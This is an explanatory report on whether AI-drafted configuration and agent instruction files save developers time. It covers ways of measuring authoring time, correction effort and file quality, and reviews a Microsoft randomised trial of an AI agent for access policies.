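# Whether AI-drafted configuration files save developers time and correction effort

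## What AI-drafted configuration files are and what "saving time" means

A configuration file is a text file of settings that control how software, a server or a network runs, such as which version of a program to install, which network port a service listens on and who may read a database. An administrator can change these settings without changing the program itself. Mistakes in these files can have serious consequences. Carreira, Saavedra and colleagues (2026), in *The Ultimate Configuration Management Tool?*, attribute a past outage of GitHub's domain-name servers to bugs in configuration scripts.

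Developers increasingly have an AI model write the first version of a configuration file, then read, correct and maintain it themselves. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) examined 349,156 GitHub pull requests to infrastructure configuration (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting). Pull requests with traces of an AI agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. The true share is probably higher, because agents do not always leave traces that researchers can detect.

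### Two families of files

System configuration files tell software or infrastructure how to run. They include Kubernetes manifests, which describe how to run applications on a group of machines, and Terraform files, which describe cloud resources to create. Build workflows, router settings and access policies belong to the same family. A task for Ansible, a tool that sets up servers over the network, can be as short as five lines:

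```yaml
- name: Write the Apache settings file
  ansible.builtin.template:
    src: /srv/httpd.j2
    dest: /etc/httpd.conf
    mode: "0644"
```

The first line is a label for human readers. The next line names a module, a ready-made piece of Ansible code, which here fills in a template and puts the result on a server. The last three lines specify where the template is, where the finished file goes, and who may read or change it ("0644" lets the owner write and everyone read). The file is written in YAML, where indentation determines which lines belong under which.

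Agent instruction files, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, have a different reader. An AI coding agent loads them at the start of its work in a project. They consist of ordinary prose and lists with light marks for headings:

```markdown
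## Tests
- Run `pnpm test` before every commit.
- Integration tests need the database on port 5433.
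## Code style
- Use TypeScript strict mode; leave `generated/` alone.
```

According to the AGENTS.md site, more than 60,000 open-source projects have an AGENTS.md file. The format has no required fields, and developers may choose any headings.

### Asking for a draft and accepting it

A draft is a file as the AI model produced it, before anyone changed it. How a developer gets one depends on the tool. A coding assistant suggests text as a person types. A typical example is Ansible Lightspeed, which Red Hat sells for Ansible. According to Red Hat's *Create task recommendations*, the developer types a task label such as "Install postgresql-server", presses Enter and waits about five seconds for the rest of the task to appear. The developer then presses Tab to accept the suggestion or Esc to reject it. A request for several tasks takes about five seconds per task, and moving the cursor during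 that time cancels the request.

A coding agent carries out a task over many steps by itself. The developer describes the result they want, and the agent writes or changes the files, often as a pull request. Agents also draft their own instruction files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command `/init` has the model read the project and write a CLAUDE.md file with the build commands, test instructions and conventions it finds. Anthropic's *Using CLAUDE.md files* calls the result "a starting point, not a finished product" and advises developers to check it for accuracy, delete generic guidance and add what the model could not infer, such as deployment processes or rules for naming branches.

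### How these files differ from ordinary code

Most configuration files are short, so a draft can save only a little typing. In Barrak and colleagues' sample, the median human pull request changed 71 lines in four files. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 agent instruction files and found a median length of 335.5 words for AGENTS.md and 485 for CLAUDE.md, though one project had a file of 329 lines. Much of the work is finding the right values and working out why a file fails. One of the 20 Ansible users whom Carreira and colleagues interviewed once spent eight hours on the punctuation of a single line, and half of the 20 called Ansible hard to debug.

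The length of a change is also a poor guide to its consequences. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) notes that changing a few lines of a router's configuration may badly disrupt a network, while a larger change may have no effect. A count of corrected lines can therefore overstate or understate how much the corrections matter.

Much of a configuration file consists of values specific to one site, such as addresses, paths, version numbers and team names. A model cannot fill these in reliably unless someone supplies them or it can look them up. *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), a study at a large demonstration network, describes a chatbot that wrote commands for Cisco's IOS XE operating system when the routers ran IOS XR, which has a different command structure. A line in the prompt might have prevented the error, but the developer would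 have had to think of it and type it, so some of the time saved on correction would have been spent on prompting.

Infrastructure programs often lack tests, the small programs developers use to check other programs. *Unleashing the Giants* (2024) found tests in 25% of public infrastructure programs. In *Automated Infrastructure as Code Program Testing* (2024), Sokolowski, Spielmann and Salvaneschi put the August 2022 share below 1% for Pulumi, a tool that lets people describe infrastructure in languages such as Python. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) found tests in about 90% of popular software projects, but popular projects make a demanding comparison, and the same study found tests in only 57.0% of its control group. The infrastructure figures are also several years old.

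Finally, a wrong value can pass every syntax check. If the Ansible task above ran on a Debian server, where Apache reads its settings from `/etc/apache2/apache2.conf`, Ansible would write the file to `/etc/httpd.conf`, report success and leave the web server unchanged. If the mode were "0666" instead of "0644", the task would still be valid, but every account on the machine could rewrite the file. *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models in CI/CD Configuration Translation* (2025) reports a subtler case from a build workflow. Because the version number 3.10 had no quotation marks, it became the decimal number 3.1, and the build ran on a different version of the language.

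Checking tools catch some errors in these files. According to HashiCorp's *terraform validate command*, Terraform's `validate` command confirms that a file is syntactically valid and internally consistent, but ignores the values a user supplies and contacts no remote service. `terraform plan` checks the file against a particular target. Ansible's documentation says its check mode reports the changes a run would make without making them. Someone still has to read that report and know which changes to expect.

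Agent instruction files have no syntax to violate. In one project that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues examined, a developer had to change `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`. Both are plausible commands, so a format check could not have caught the error. Anthropic now offers an audit command that looks for contradictions and references to nonexistent files or commands, which should catch the more obvious mistakes.

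### The time account

Authoring time is all the time a person spends getting a file to the point of use. With an AI draft, that means writing the prompt, waiting for the answer, reading it and correcting it. Some errors surface only after the developer has accepted the file, so a full account has one more item:

**net saving = manual time − (prompting + waiting + reading + correcting) − later rework**

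In an invented example, a developer needs 30 minutes to write a file by hand. With an AI draft, she spends 3 minutes on the prompt, 2 waiting, 8 reading and 9 correcting. That totals 22 minutes, so she has saved 8 when she accepts the file. But one file in four later fails and takes 20 minutes to repair, which averages 5 minutes per file and reduces the net saving to 3 minutes.

Researchers usually express such results as a time change, the percentage by which AI access changes completion time, with a minus sign for faster work. In the example, a study that stops timing when the developer accepts the file would find −27%, while one that also counts the repairs would find −10%. The second figure averages three files in four that save 8 minutes each and a fourth that loses 12. If the repair rate rose from 25% to 40%, the average saving would be zero.

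Later rework should include only the repairs beyond those a hand-written file would have needed, because hand-written files fail too. Waiting takes up little of a developer's time if they can do something else meanwhile, which is easier during an agent's long run than during a five-second pause while editing. Reading time grows with the size of the draft. Barrak and colleagues found that pull requests in which developers submitted an agent's work under their own names had a median of 302 changed lines, about four times the median for human-written ones, although differences in the tasks may explain some of that gap.

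Correction effort is the work of turning a draft into an acceptable file, and it is the part of the job that varies most. Researchers measure it in time, edits or mental load. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of AI-written build files, separates drafts that run after trivial edits, such as filling in an obvious placeholder, from drafts that need a real fix, such as a missing key or a wrong value. Filling in a placeholder may take seconds, but correcting a wrong value may take much longer because the developer first has to notice it.

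For agent instruction files, time spent has to be counted over a longer period. Between 59% and 67% of the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected, depending on the tool, had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). Much of that work was adding new instructions as the project went on, which a developer would have had to do whoever wrote the first version. The file's value also depends partly on how well the agent performs with it, which the experiments on AGENTS.md files try to measure.

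### The counterfactual

Manual time is the hardest item to measure because the manual work never happened. It is the time the same person would have taken without the AI draft, which depends on how they would have written the file. Few developers start from an empty page. In *Automation and Reuse Practices in GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), a survey of people who maintain build workflows on GitHub, a majority said they copy and paste code instead of using GitHub's reuse features.

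Suppose the developer in the example has a similar file from an earlier project and can adapt it in 20 minutes. The draft still takes 22 minutes plus an average of 5 for rework, so the net saving of 3 minutes becomes a loss of 7. Comparing the draft with writing from scratch would credit the AI with time that the old file would have saved anyway. A fair comparison also counts the time spent later fixing errors that spread from the old file to every copy. However, many of the site-specific values in the old file are already right, which is not true of a fresh draft.

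Sometimes the alternative to an AI-drafted file is no file. Anthropic advises developers to put into CLAUDE.md whatever they would otherwise explain to the agent again, so the time spent on an instruction file may need to be compared with the time spent retyping the same correction across sessions. A developer who would never have written the file saves no writing time, so any gain has to come from having it.

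### Trials, confidence intervals and selection effects

Researchers cannot time the same person doing a task for the first time both with and without AI help, so they compare groups. The soundest way to form the groups is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which people or tasks get AI help. With enough people or tasks, the groups should differ little apart from the AI help.

Estimates still vary somewhat by chance. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that indicates how precise it is. A 95% interval is computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Barrak and colleagues estimate that maintainers merge (accept) pull requests from openly declared agents 8.4 percentage points less often than human ones in the same project, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 12.3 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely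 to explain the difference. A hypothetical time change of −10% with an interval from −30% to +10% would leave open whether AI help saved or added time.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. One affected the merge rates of the same pull requests. Across all projects, maintainers merged 87.4% of those in which developers had submitted an agent's work under their own name and 78.9% of human ones, but within the same projects they merged the agent-written ones 4.0 percentage points less often. Developers had used agents more in projects that accept most proposals anyway, where maintainers merged 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Estimates of time savings could be distorted in the same way if developers turn to AI mainly for files they expect to be easy.

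There is plenty of evidence on how AI drafts do on automated checks, such as whether a file is valid. Project histories are also plentiful, but they record what developers changed and accepted, and seldom how long it took. Some companies have telemetry, the automatic records of what users do in a tool, and a study of Ansible Lightspeed uses such records. Surveys are easy to run but depend on people's own estimates of their time. Trials that time developers mostly cover ordinary programming, and their results vary. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review, covers a 24-person study that found significant gains from AI help and an experiment with an editor plug-in that found no significant difference in completion time. Few studies time people as they correct AI-drafted configuration files.

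## How authoring time, correction effort and quality are measured

Researchers who time developers at this work have to decide when to start and stop the clock and which activities to count, and they decide differently. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that some studies measured task completion time directly, in anything from seconds to percentage changes, while others asked participants to rate it. Because of this variety, readers can usually compare studies only on whether work got faster or slower, not by how much.

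### Stopwatches, recordings and time stamps

The simplest method is to time someone doing a set task. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a web-based code editor that automatically records how long a participant takes to write code that passes hidden tests, so submitting broken code does not shorten the recorded time. This method requires tests, which infrastructure programs often lack.

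Measured authoring time also depends on when timing starts. In *Reading Between the Lines*, an earlier study of GitHub Copilot, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) timed each participant from their first line of code, which left out any reading and thinking before that. If a developer asked a chatbot for a Kubernetes file and pasted in the answer, the same rule would leave out the time spent writing the prompt and waiting for the answer.

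A screen recording shows what the person was doing at each moment, such as reading the draft, searching the documentation or retyping a value, but someone has to watch it. In *What's DAT?*, Beller, Park and colleagues (2025) recorded developers at Meta working on about 20 code changes and transcribed their actions to the second. Some developers switched between tools in less than a second, and the annotators struggled to keep track, especially when a developer had several changes under way. People may also work differently when they know someone will watch the recording. A recording also ends when the task ends, so it misses a repair made the following week.

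Time stamps are easy to collect because version control and review tools already save them. However, the time from first commit to merge includes breaks, nights and the wait for a reviewer. According to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), most research on code review uses the whole interval from publication to merge or abandonment, while Meta counts only the time when a change is under review or waiting for review. Such intervals work poorly for short configuration files. If a ten-minute edit waits two days for approval, a five-minute saving is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in waiting times.

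### Active time and diff authoring time

Companies with telemetry can try to count only the minutes a developer spends working. One of Meta's first attempts divided a developer's coding time over a period by the number of changes published, which gave an average but not the time any single change took. Another measured the time from the start of coding to release, so it counted the same minutes twice when a developer alternated between two changes.

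Meta replaced both with diff authoring time, or DAT ("diff" is Meta's word for a pull request). The operating system records which application is in front and whether the person is using the keyboard or mouse, and the version control system records each commit. An algorithm assigns each stretch of editing to the next commit, since that commit contains what the developer typed before it, and adds up the stretches for all the commits in one change. It also adds the few minutes before a stretch if the developer spent them in an approved coding tool with no link to version control, such as a separate terminal. Two changes by the same person never share a minute, because only one application can be in front at a time.

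On the 20 or so recorded changes, DAT was on average within 5% of the transcribed time. Where DAT and the transcription disagreed, rechecking the video often showed that DAT was right. Beller and colleagues also asked developers to estimate their time on 968 finished changes, and the estimates were slightly higher than DAT. They treat DAT as a lower bound because it leaves out meetings, sketches on paper and any editing that never leads to a commit.

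That last gap matters for AI drafts. If a developer spends 20 minutes on a poor Terraform draft and then passes the job to a colleague, there is no commit and the 20 minutes are not counted. Developers who work in an unsupported editor and paste in the result also get an artificially low DAT. The same could happen when someone refines a draft in a chatbot's browser window and pastes in the finished file.

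A few changes take far longer than the rest, so Meta caps the longest 1% of DAT values at the 99th percentile before averaging. The cap keeps the average stable, but it also reduces the weight of rare cases such as the eight hours that one Ansible user lost to the punctuation of a single line. If AI drafts make such cases more or less common, the capped average will understate the difference.

Small savings are also hard to detect. An experiment on about 10,000 changes showed that a better-checked testing tool cut DAT by about 14%, but minor improvements to the interface of developer tools often had no significant effect. If a draft saves two minutes on a short YAML file, detecting the saving may require a very large sample.

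### When the developer does something else

All of these methods are easier to interpret when one person works on one thing. An agent may run for 20 minutes while the developer turns to another task. Suppose a developer would need 30 minutes to write a Terraform file by hand. At 9:00 she spends three minutes on a prompt, and the agent then works until 9:23. She is busy with something else and does not return until 9:30. She reads and corrects the draft for 12 minutes and commits it at 9:42. Afterwards she needs four minutes to find her place in the other task. The result depends on the clock:

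| What the study counts | Minutes | Time change against 30 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Time stamps, from first prompt to commit | 42 | +40% |
| Active time on the file | 15 | −50% |
| Active time, plus finding her place in the other task | 19 | −37% |

All of these figures are correct. A colleague waiting for the new server cares about the 42 minutes, while her employer, who pays for her time, cares about the 15 or 19. The lowest figure is the easiest to get from telemetry, because the logs don't link the four minutes to the Terraform file. If she ran three agents at once, adding up the time-stamp intervals could give a total longer than her working day.

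DAT would handle most of this example correctly, because it would assign the time she spent on the other task to that task. But if she had watched the agent without touching the keyboard, DAT would have counted much of the wait as inactivity. And if the agent had committed its work in the same copy of the project that she was editing, the algorithm could have assigned her editing to the agent's commit. Beller and colleagues, who mention coding agents only briefly, expected that slow agents might at first make DAT worse, since a developer could do the same work in less time. This applies more to a developer who follows the agent's work than to one who leaves it to run.

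### Time, edits and mental load

Translators faced the problem of measuring correction effort long before programmers did. They call the correction of machine translation "post-editing", and the standard way of describing the effort comes from Hans-Peter Krings. His German thesis on the subject dates from 1994 and appeared in English in 2001, according to Jakobsen's *Book review*. Krings had people correct translations on paper while a camera recorded them. His set-up has aged, but as O’Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, explains, researchers still use his division of the effort into three parts:

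- **Temporal effort** is the time the correction takes.
- **Technical effort** is the physical editing: what the person deletes, types, moves and pastes.
- **Cognitive effort** is the mental work of reading, noticing an error, understanding it and deciding what to do.

Time, number of edits and mental effort may not rise and fall together. Renaming a server in 40 places takes little thought but many edits, unless the text editor can change them all in one step. Correcting a network address range may take one keystroke but half an hour of working out which machines should be able to reach which. O'Brien adds that translators may produce text faster with machine translation and still end the day more tired. Researchers who measured only time would count that as a clear success and miss the fatigue.

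### Edit distance and the human-targeted edit rate

Technical effort is the easiest part of correction effort to calculate afterwards, because it needs only the draft and the corrected file. Edit distance measures it as the smallest number of operations that turns one text into the other. A common version, the Levenshtein distance, counts single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions. For example, the distance from "drink" to "drunk" is 1, for one substitution.

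Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, count words instead of characters and add a fourth operation, which moves a run of words to another place. Every operation costs 1, however far the words move. In the human-targeted edit rate, or HTER, a person first corrects the machine's draft while changing as little as possible, and a program then compares the two versions:

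**HTER = fewest word edits from draft to corrected text ÷ length of the reference text in words**

Snover and colleagues calculated HTER by dividing the number of edits by the average length of existing translations. People often describe the divisor as the length of the corrected text, but that would have let annotators lower the score by writing longer corrections. A configuration file seldom has an independent reference version, so in practice a researcher has to divide by the length of the corrected file. A developer who leaves a draft's redundant settings in place then lowers the rate both by making fewer edits and by ending up with a longer file.

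The human correction step is worth the effort. Snover and colleagues tested two translation systems on 100 Arabic sentences. The edit rate was 49.6% when measured against existing translations and 33.5% when measured against corrected versions of the systems' own output, so about a third of the apparent errors were only differences in wording. Configuration files have the same problem, since two correct Kubernetes files can list their settings in a different order and use different names. Comparing an AI draft with an existing hand-written file would count all of these differences as errors.

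HTER is still a weak indicator of time spent. The annotators needed three to seven minutes per sentence, far longer than it takes to type a few words. Unlike working developers, they had also been coached to keep the number of edits low. A developer may reorder settings or rename things out of preference, and every such change raises HTER.

Other formulas may track time better. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) compared several measures with the time people spent editing AI-written text. It found that the traditional measures tracked editing time poorly, while a distance based on data compression had a correlation with it of up to 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Compression stores repeated passages compactly, so a pasted paragraph counts as one small step instead of hundreds of characters. That should also help with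 configuration files in which developers paste whole blocks, but it cannot help when the hard part is finding the error.

### A two-character correction

Suppose a model drafts this Kubernetes manifest for a program that needs about 400 mebibytes of memory (a mebibyte is 1,048,576 bytes):

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: report-builder
spec:
  containers:
  - name: app
    image: example.com/report:2.4
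    resources:
      requests:
        cpu: 250m
        memory: 400m
```

The last line is wrong. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, a lower-case "m" after a memory value means thousandths of a byte, so 400m requests 0.4 bytes. The documentation says someone who types this probably meant 400Mi (mebibytes) or 400M (megabytes). The correct value, 400Mi, is 419,430,400 bytes, about a billion times as much. The mistake is easy to overlook because "m" is correct in the line above, where it means thousandths of a processor core and 250m is a quarter of a core.

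Kubernetes accepts the file. Recent versions print a warning about a fractional number of bytes, which is easy to miss in the output of an automated pipeline. What happens next depends on how busy the machines are:

1. Kubernetes uses the memory request to choose a machine with enough room. A request for 0.4 bytes fits almost anywhere, including on a machine that is nearly full.
2. The program starts and works normally, because a container may use more memory than it requested as long as the machine has some to spare.
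3. When the machine runs short of memory, Kubernetes is likely to remove programs that use more than they requested. This one always does.

The program might run for weeks without trouble on a quiet test machine. When it does stop, the developer will see an out-of-memory report and may well look for a fault in the program before suspecting the manifest. A developer who notices the "m" may still misread it. In a 2022 forum thread, *what is the unit of lower case m and k*, one user insisted that the "m" after a memory figure referred to the processor, and another guessed that it meant thousandths of a bit.

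The correction replaces "m" with "M" and adds an "i", so the Levenshtein distance is 2. The corrected file has 185 characters, not counting line breaks, which makes the character edit rate 2 ÷ 185, or about 1.1%. In words separated by spaces, the file has 20 and one of them changes:

**HTER = 1 ÷ 20 = 5%**

Both figures make the draft look nearly perfect. An expert who knows the suffixes might fix it in 20 seconds, while someone else might need an afternoon, but the edit rate would be 5% for both. The rate would also be 5% for a developer who left the memory line alone and renamed the program from "report-builder" to "reports" as a matter of taste. Measured in characters, the renaming would look like four times as much work as the repair, with eight edits against two.

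File length distorts the rate further. If the same line were in a 200-word manifest, the rate would fall to 0.5%, although the developer would have ten times as much text to search. An edit rate can still be useful for comparing two models on the same files, since it roughly indicates how much of each draft survives. It is least reliable as an estimate of time saved when drafts are almost right.

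### Measuring mental load

Cognitive effort would include the search for the wrong suffix, but nobody can observe it directly. O'Brien describes several indirect measures. People can think aloud as they work, which slows them down. They can comment on a recording afterwards, though they may have forgotten some of their difficulties. Eye trackers record how long a person looks at each part of the screen and how wide the pupils are, but they are expensive and need steady lighting and a participant who keeps fairly still.

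Questionnaires are much cheaper, and the best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, the person rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Higher numbers mean a heavier load, so on the performance scale 0 means perfect and 100 means failure. In the original version, the person also chooses, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the load. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight.

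A developer who has just tracked down the memory error might rate the six scales 80, 10, 40, 30, 70 and 70, in the order above. The plain average, which many researchers use, is 50. If she chose the scales 5, 0, 2, 2, 3 and 3 times, the weighted score is 960 ÷ 15 = 64. The scores differ partly because physical demand has a sixth of the weight in the plain average, although it hardly matters when someone edits a text file. Studies that use different versions of the score are therefore hard to compare.

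People use rating scales differently, so the most informative comparison is between the same person's scores with and without an AI draft. Even then, each score covers the whole task, so it doesn't show which lines caused trouble.

### Programmers who label their own sessions

Mozannar and colleagues divided coding sessions into activities by having programmers label recordings of their own work. Twenty-one programmers at a large company each completed a short coding task with Copilot, taking about 12 minutes on average. Within minutes of finishing, each participant watched a recording of the session, split wherever Copilot had shown a suggestion or the programmer had accepted or rejected one. Participants labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as "writing new code" or "waiting for a suggestion", and applied 3,137 labels in total.

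Checking suggestions took 22.4% of session time, more than any other activity. Writing new code took about 14% and waiting about 4%. Developers spent just over half the time on activities that existed only because of Copilot, including writing prompts and editing its suggestions.

These early results come from 21 participants using the August 2022 version of Copilot, which offered short suggestions as they typed. Eleven had never used Copilot before, nineteen wrote Python, and none worked on configuration files. An agent that delivers a few hundred lines at once may demand much more checking, or developers may trust it more and check less. The study had no group without Copilot, so the 22.4% is a share of the participants' time, not a measure of time lost to Copilot. Without it, they would have spent some of those minutes writing code or searching for examples.

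Mozannar and colleagues found that programmers often accepted a suggestion in order to read it properly later. When the researchers included checking done after acceptance, the average checking time for these suggestions rose from about 3 seconds to 15. Programmers later edited 53% of them, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting. Timing that stops at acceptance would therefore miss most of this work.

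Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after some time, such as ten minutes. The "strong acceptance rate" in research on Ansible Lightspeed also depends on what happens after acceptance. Another problem with plain acceptance rates is that, in *The RealHumanEval*, they correlated with how helpful programmers found the model, but not necessarily with how well the programmers performed.

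Labelling has its own errors, because each piece of the recording gets a single label and a quick check during a stretch of typing is not counted. Participants could not label 6.5% of the session time, mostly because the video was unclear. Still, a study of configuration files could use the same method, with labels such as "looking up a value" or "working out why the file failed", to show how developers spend their time.

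### Measuring the quality of the accepted file

Saving time means little if the resulting file is worse, so a study also needs to measure quality. The available measures differ mainly in how long they take to produce a result.

Syntax and schema checks take seconds. A schema lists the fields a file may contain and the type of value each one accepts. In a bug report to Percona (2024), a database software company, Kubernetes rejected a file because a processor request was a decimal number where the schema allowed only whole numbers or text. A schema check would accept 400m as a memory request, since text is allowed there.

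Security scanners compare a file with a list of risky settings, such as a container that runs with administrator rights or storage that anyone on the internet can read. Their warnings are easy to count, but not every warning is an error. For example, the images on a public website are supposed to be public. Scanners also don't account for local rules, such as which team may read which database. A low count may mean that the scanner checks few settings rather than that the file is safe. Some studies of router configuration feed the output of such tools back to the model and measure "leverage", the number of automatic correction prompts for each prompt a person has to write.

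Deployment is a stricter test because the file has to work with real machines, images and permissions. It is also slower and more expensive, and a successful deployment shows only that the system started. The faulty manifest above, for example, would deploy successfully on a test machine.

Researchers can also draw on human judgement by recording whether a reviewer accepted the file, how many rounds of changes it took and what the comments were about. Merges are the easiest of these outcomes to count, but they depend on the reviewer's standards and workload as well as on the file. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) use merged pull requests as a proxy for output in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, a study of developers at Microsoft, but warn that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

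The slowest measures follow the file after acceptance and come closest to capturing maintained quality, meaning how well the file keeps working and how easy it is to change. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) notes that the DORA measures, a widely used set of indicators for software delivery, include the share of changes that cause a failure and the time taken to restore service. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) pairs DAT with outages and code complexity, and this combination guards against mistaking hasty work for productive work.

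Such records are hard to interpret for a single file. Someone has to trace each outage to the change that caused it and know whether an AI model drafted that change. A later edit may fix a mistake or only adjust for new servers the company has bought. The 400m error might surface in the first busy week or after six months, so a study that stops after 30 days could record the file as a success.

An agent instruction file is not deployed, so researchers instead check whether the commands in it exist and work, and whether an agent completes more tasks with the file than without it.

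### Why "minutes to fix" are not observed minutes

SonarQube, a static analyser (a program that examines code without running it), estimates how long the problems it finds should take to fix. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) uses these estimates to compare Python solutions by people with solutions by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It concludes that the model's code had fewer bugs and needed less effort to fix overall.

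SonarQube estimated the repair time for that code using a formula for each rule, and nobody timed an actual repair. Some rules add a fixed number of minutes for every violation, and others add more minutes as the problem grows, for example as a function becomes more complicated. SonarQube adds these up, so the total is a weighted count of rule violations, expressed in minutes.

The estimate can be too high or too low. If a rule allows five minutes for each repeated value and a file repeats the same port number 12 times, the estimate is an hour, but a developer using search and replace needs about a minute. Errors that no rule describes add nothing to the estimate. For example, a memory request of 400m would pass a rule that only requires every container to have a memory request, so the estimate would leave out any time the developer later spends looking for the error.

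Because the formula is the same for every file, the figures can still show whether one set of files breaks more rules, or more serious ones, than another. They can't provide the correction time for the time account, which requires timing developers as they make the corrections.

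## Randomised trials of AI help with configuration work

Microsoft has published two randomised trials that time administrators doing configuration work with and without AI help. In the 2025 trial, people with an AI agent finished four access-policy tasks in about 35% less time than a control group and scored 48% higher, but they only read policies and answered questions about them, without editing a live one. No published randomised trial appears to time people writing or correcting Terraform, Kubernetes, Ansible or build-workflow files with AI help, so the evidence on those files is much weaker.

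### An agent that proposes access policies

Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, tested an agent for Entra, Microsoft's service for managing user accounts and sign-ins. Entra administrators maintain conditional access policies, which set who may sign in to what and under which conditions. For example, a policy might require a second proof of identity from anyone signing in from outside the office. The agent reads an organisation's policies and suggests changes. It can also create a new policy in a mode that records what the policy would do without enforcing it, for an administrator to review and approve.

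The researchers hired 162 administrators through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and randomly assigned 83 to the control group and 79 to the group with the agent. Most (129) said they had worked in identity management for more than three years. All participants worked on the same simulated small organisation. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools, so the trial measures what the agent adds to those tools. Participants who finished in good faith earned $35, and the top 30% for speed and accuracy combined earned between $55 and $85.

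The four tasks match the four jobs that Microsoft designed the agent to do:

- Merge policies: find two overlapping policies and propose a combined one. Participants scored 1 if they identified both policies, 0.5 for one and 0 for neither.
- Find missing policies: compare the organisation's policies with a list of recommended ones and name those it lacks. The list followed "Zero Trust", an approach to security that trusts no user or device by default.
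- Plan a phased rollout: choose which groups of users should get a new policy in each of the first four phases. A language model graded the plans.
- Add new users: find the new users whom the existing policies miss and add them to the right one. Participants scored 1 if they named the correct policy and at least half of the correct users, and 0 otherwise.

The score for missing policies is an F1 score, which combines the share of the policies a person named that were really missing with the share of the missing policies that the person named. If an organisation lacks four policies and someone names two, one of them correctly, the shares are 1/2 and 1/4 and the F1 score is 0.33. A perfect score is 1.

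| Task | Score, control | Score, agent | Change in score | Minutes, control | Minutes, agent | Time change, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge policies | 0.44 | 0.60 | +51% | 32.58* | 13.02* | −60% |
| Find missing policies | 0.15 | 0.46 | +204% | 4.46 | 3.29 | −31% |
| Plan a phased rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 | +18% | 16.42 | 11.39 | −37% |
| Add new users | 0.49 | 0.76 | +54% | 16.60* | 9.12* | −45% |
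| All four | 1.80 | 2.66 | +48% | 61.86 | 40.40 | −43% |

Times marked with an asterisk cover only the participants who answered correctly. The +51% for merging policies adjusts for participants' experience, and the unadjusted averages give +36%.

The agent raised the average total score from 45% to 67% of the 4 available points. The largest relative gain was on the missing policies task, where control participants spent less than five minutes and scored 0.15, which suggests that many gave up. Participants with the agent scored 0.46, three times as high, but they were still overlooking missing policies, naming ones the organisation already had, or both.

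### Holding accuracy constant

Times are hard to compare when one group gives better answers. If control participants give up early and submit something wrong, the control group looks faster than it would be at doing the job properly. The pay rules made this more likely, because they rewarded speed as well as accuracy. Bono and colleagues therefore estimated how long the control group would have needed to match the agent group's scores:

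1. They plotted each control participant's time against their score and fitted a straight line, T = α + βA. Here T is the time, A is the score, and β is the number of extra minutes that go with one extra point.
2. They put the agent group's average score into this line, which gave a predicted time for a control group with the same accuracy.
3. They compared the predicted time with the agent group's actual average time.

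The published figures imply a predicted time of about 71 minutes, since 40.40 minutes is 43% less than that. The raw and adjusted results then compare as follows:

**raw: (40.40 − 61.86) ÷ 61.86 = −35%**

**adjusted: (40.40 − 71) ÷ 71 = −43%**

Participants' recorded times account for 21 of the roughly 30 minutes in the adjusted saving. The other nine are an estimate, based on the line, of how much longer the control group would have needed to give better answers.

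That estimate assumes the line shows how much the same person would improve by spending more time. This is hard to defend, because the line compares different people, some of whom took longer and scored higher. For the missing policies, the published figures imply that the control group could have tripled its score, from 0.15 to 0.45, in about 20 extra seconds. That is implausible for people who had already spent four and a half minutes on the task. If better answers would have taken them much longer, the adjustment is too small and the agent's advantage on that task is larger than 31%.

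For merging policies and adding users, the researchers used a simpler method, comparing the times of only those people who answered correctly. Randomisation made the two groups similar at the start, but the agent affected who answered correctly. When adding users, about 41 of the 83 control participants succeeded, compared with about 60 of the 79 with the agent. The people who succeeded with the agent probably include some who would have failed without it, so the comparison is no longer between similar groups.

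Counting only people who answered correctly could change the result a lot. If the total is the sum of the four task times, the control group as a whole averaged about 41 minutes on these two tasks and the agent group about 26, or 37% less. Among people who answered correctly, the times add up to 49 minutes for the control group and 22 for the agent group, or 55% less. Correct answers took longer than average in the control group, probably because people who gave up stopped early, but less time than average with the agent.

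The researchers also estimated how much of the adjusted saving could be due to chance by recalculating it on many random resamples of the control group (a bootstrap). They did not resample the agent group, so the interval leaves out chance variation among its 79 members and is too narrow. The savings are large enough that this probably doesn't change their direction. The raw 35% time saving is more reliable than the adjusted one because it compares everyone randomly assigned to each group. It should be read together with the higher scores.

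### What the trial leaves out

Participants had read-only access to Entra and entered their answers in a survey. The trial's times therefore include finding information, reading the agent's suggestions and deciding what to answer, but not putting a policy into force, discovering that it locks someone out or repairing it. The scoring was also more forgiving than live work. Someone who added only half of the uncovered users to a policy got full marks, although in a real organisation the other half would remain unprotected.

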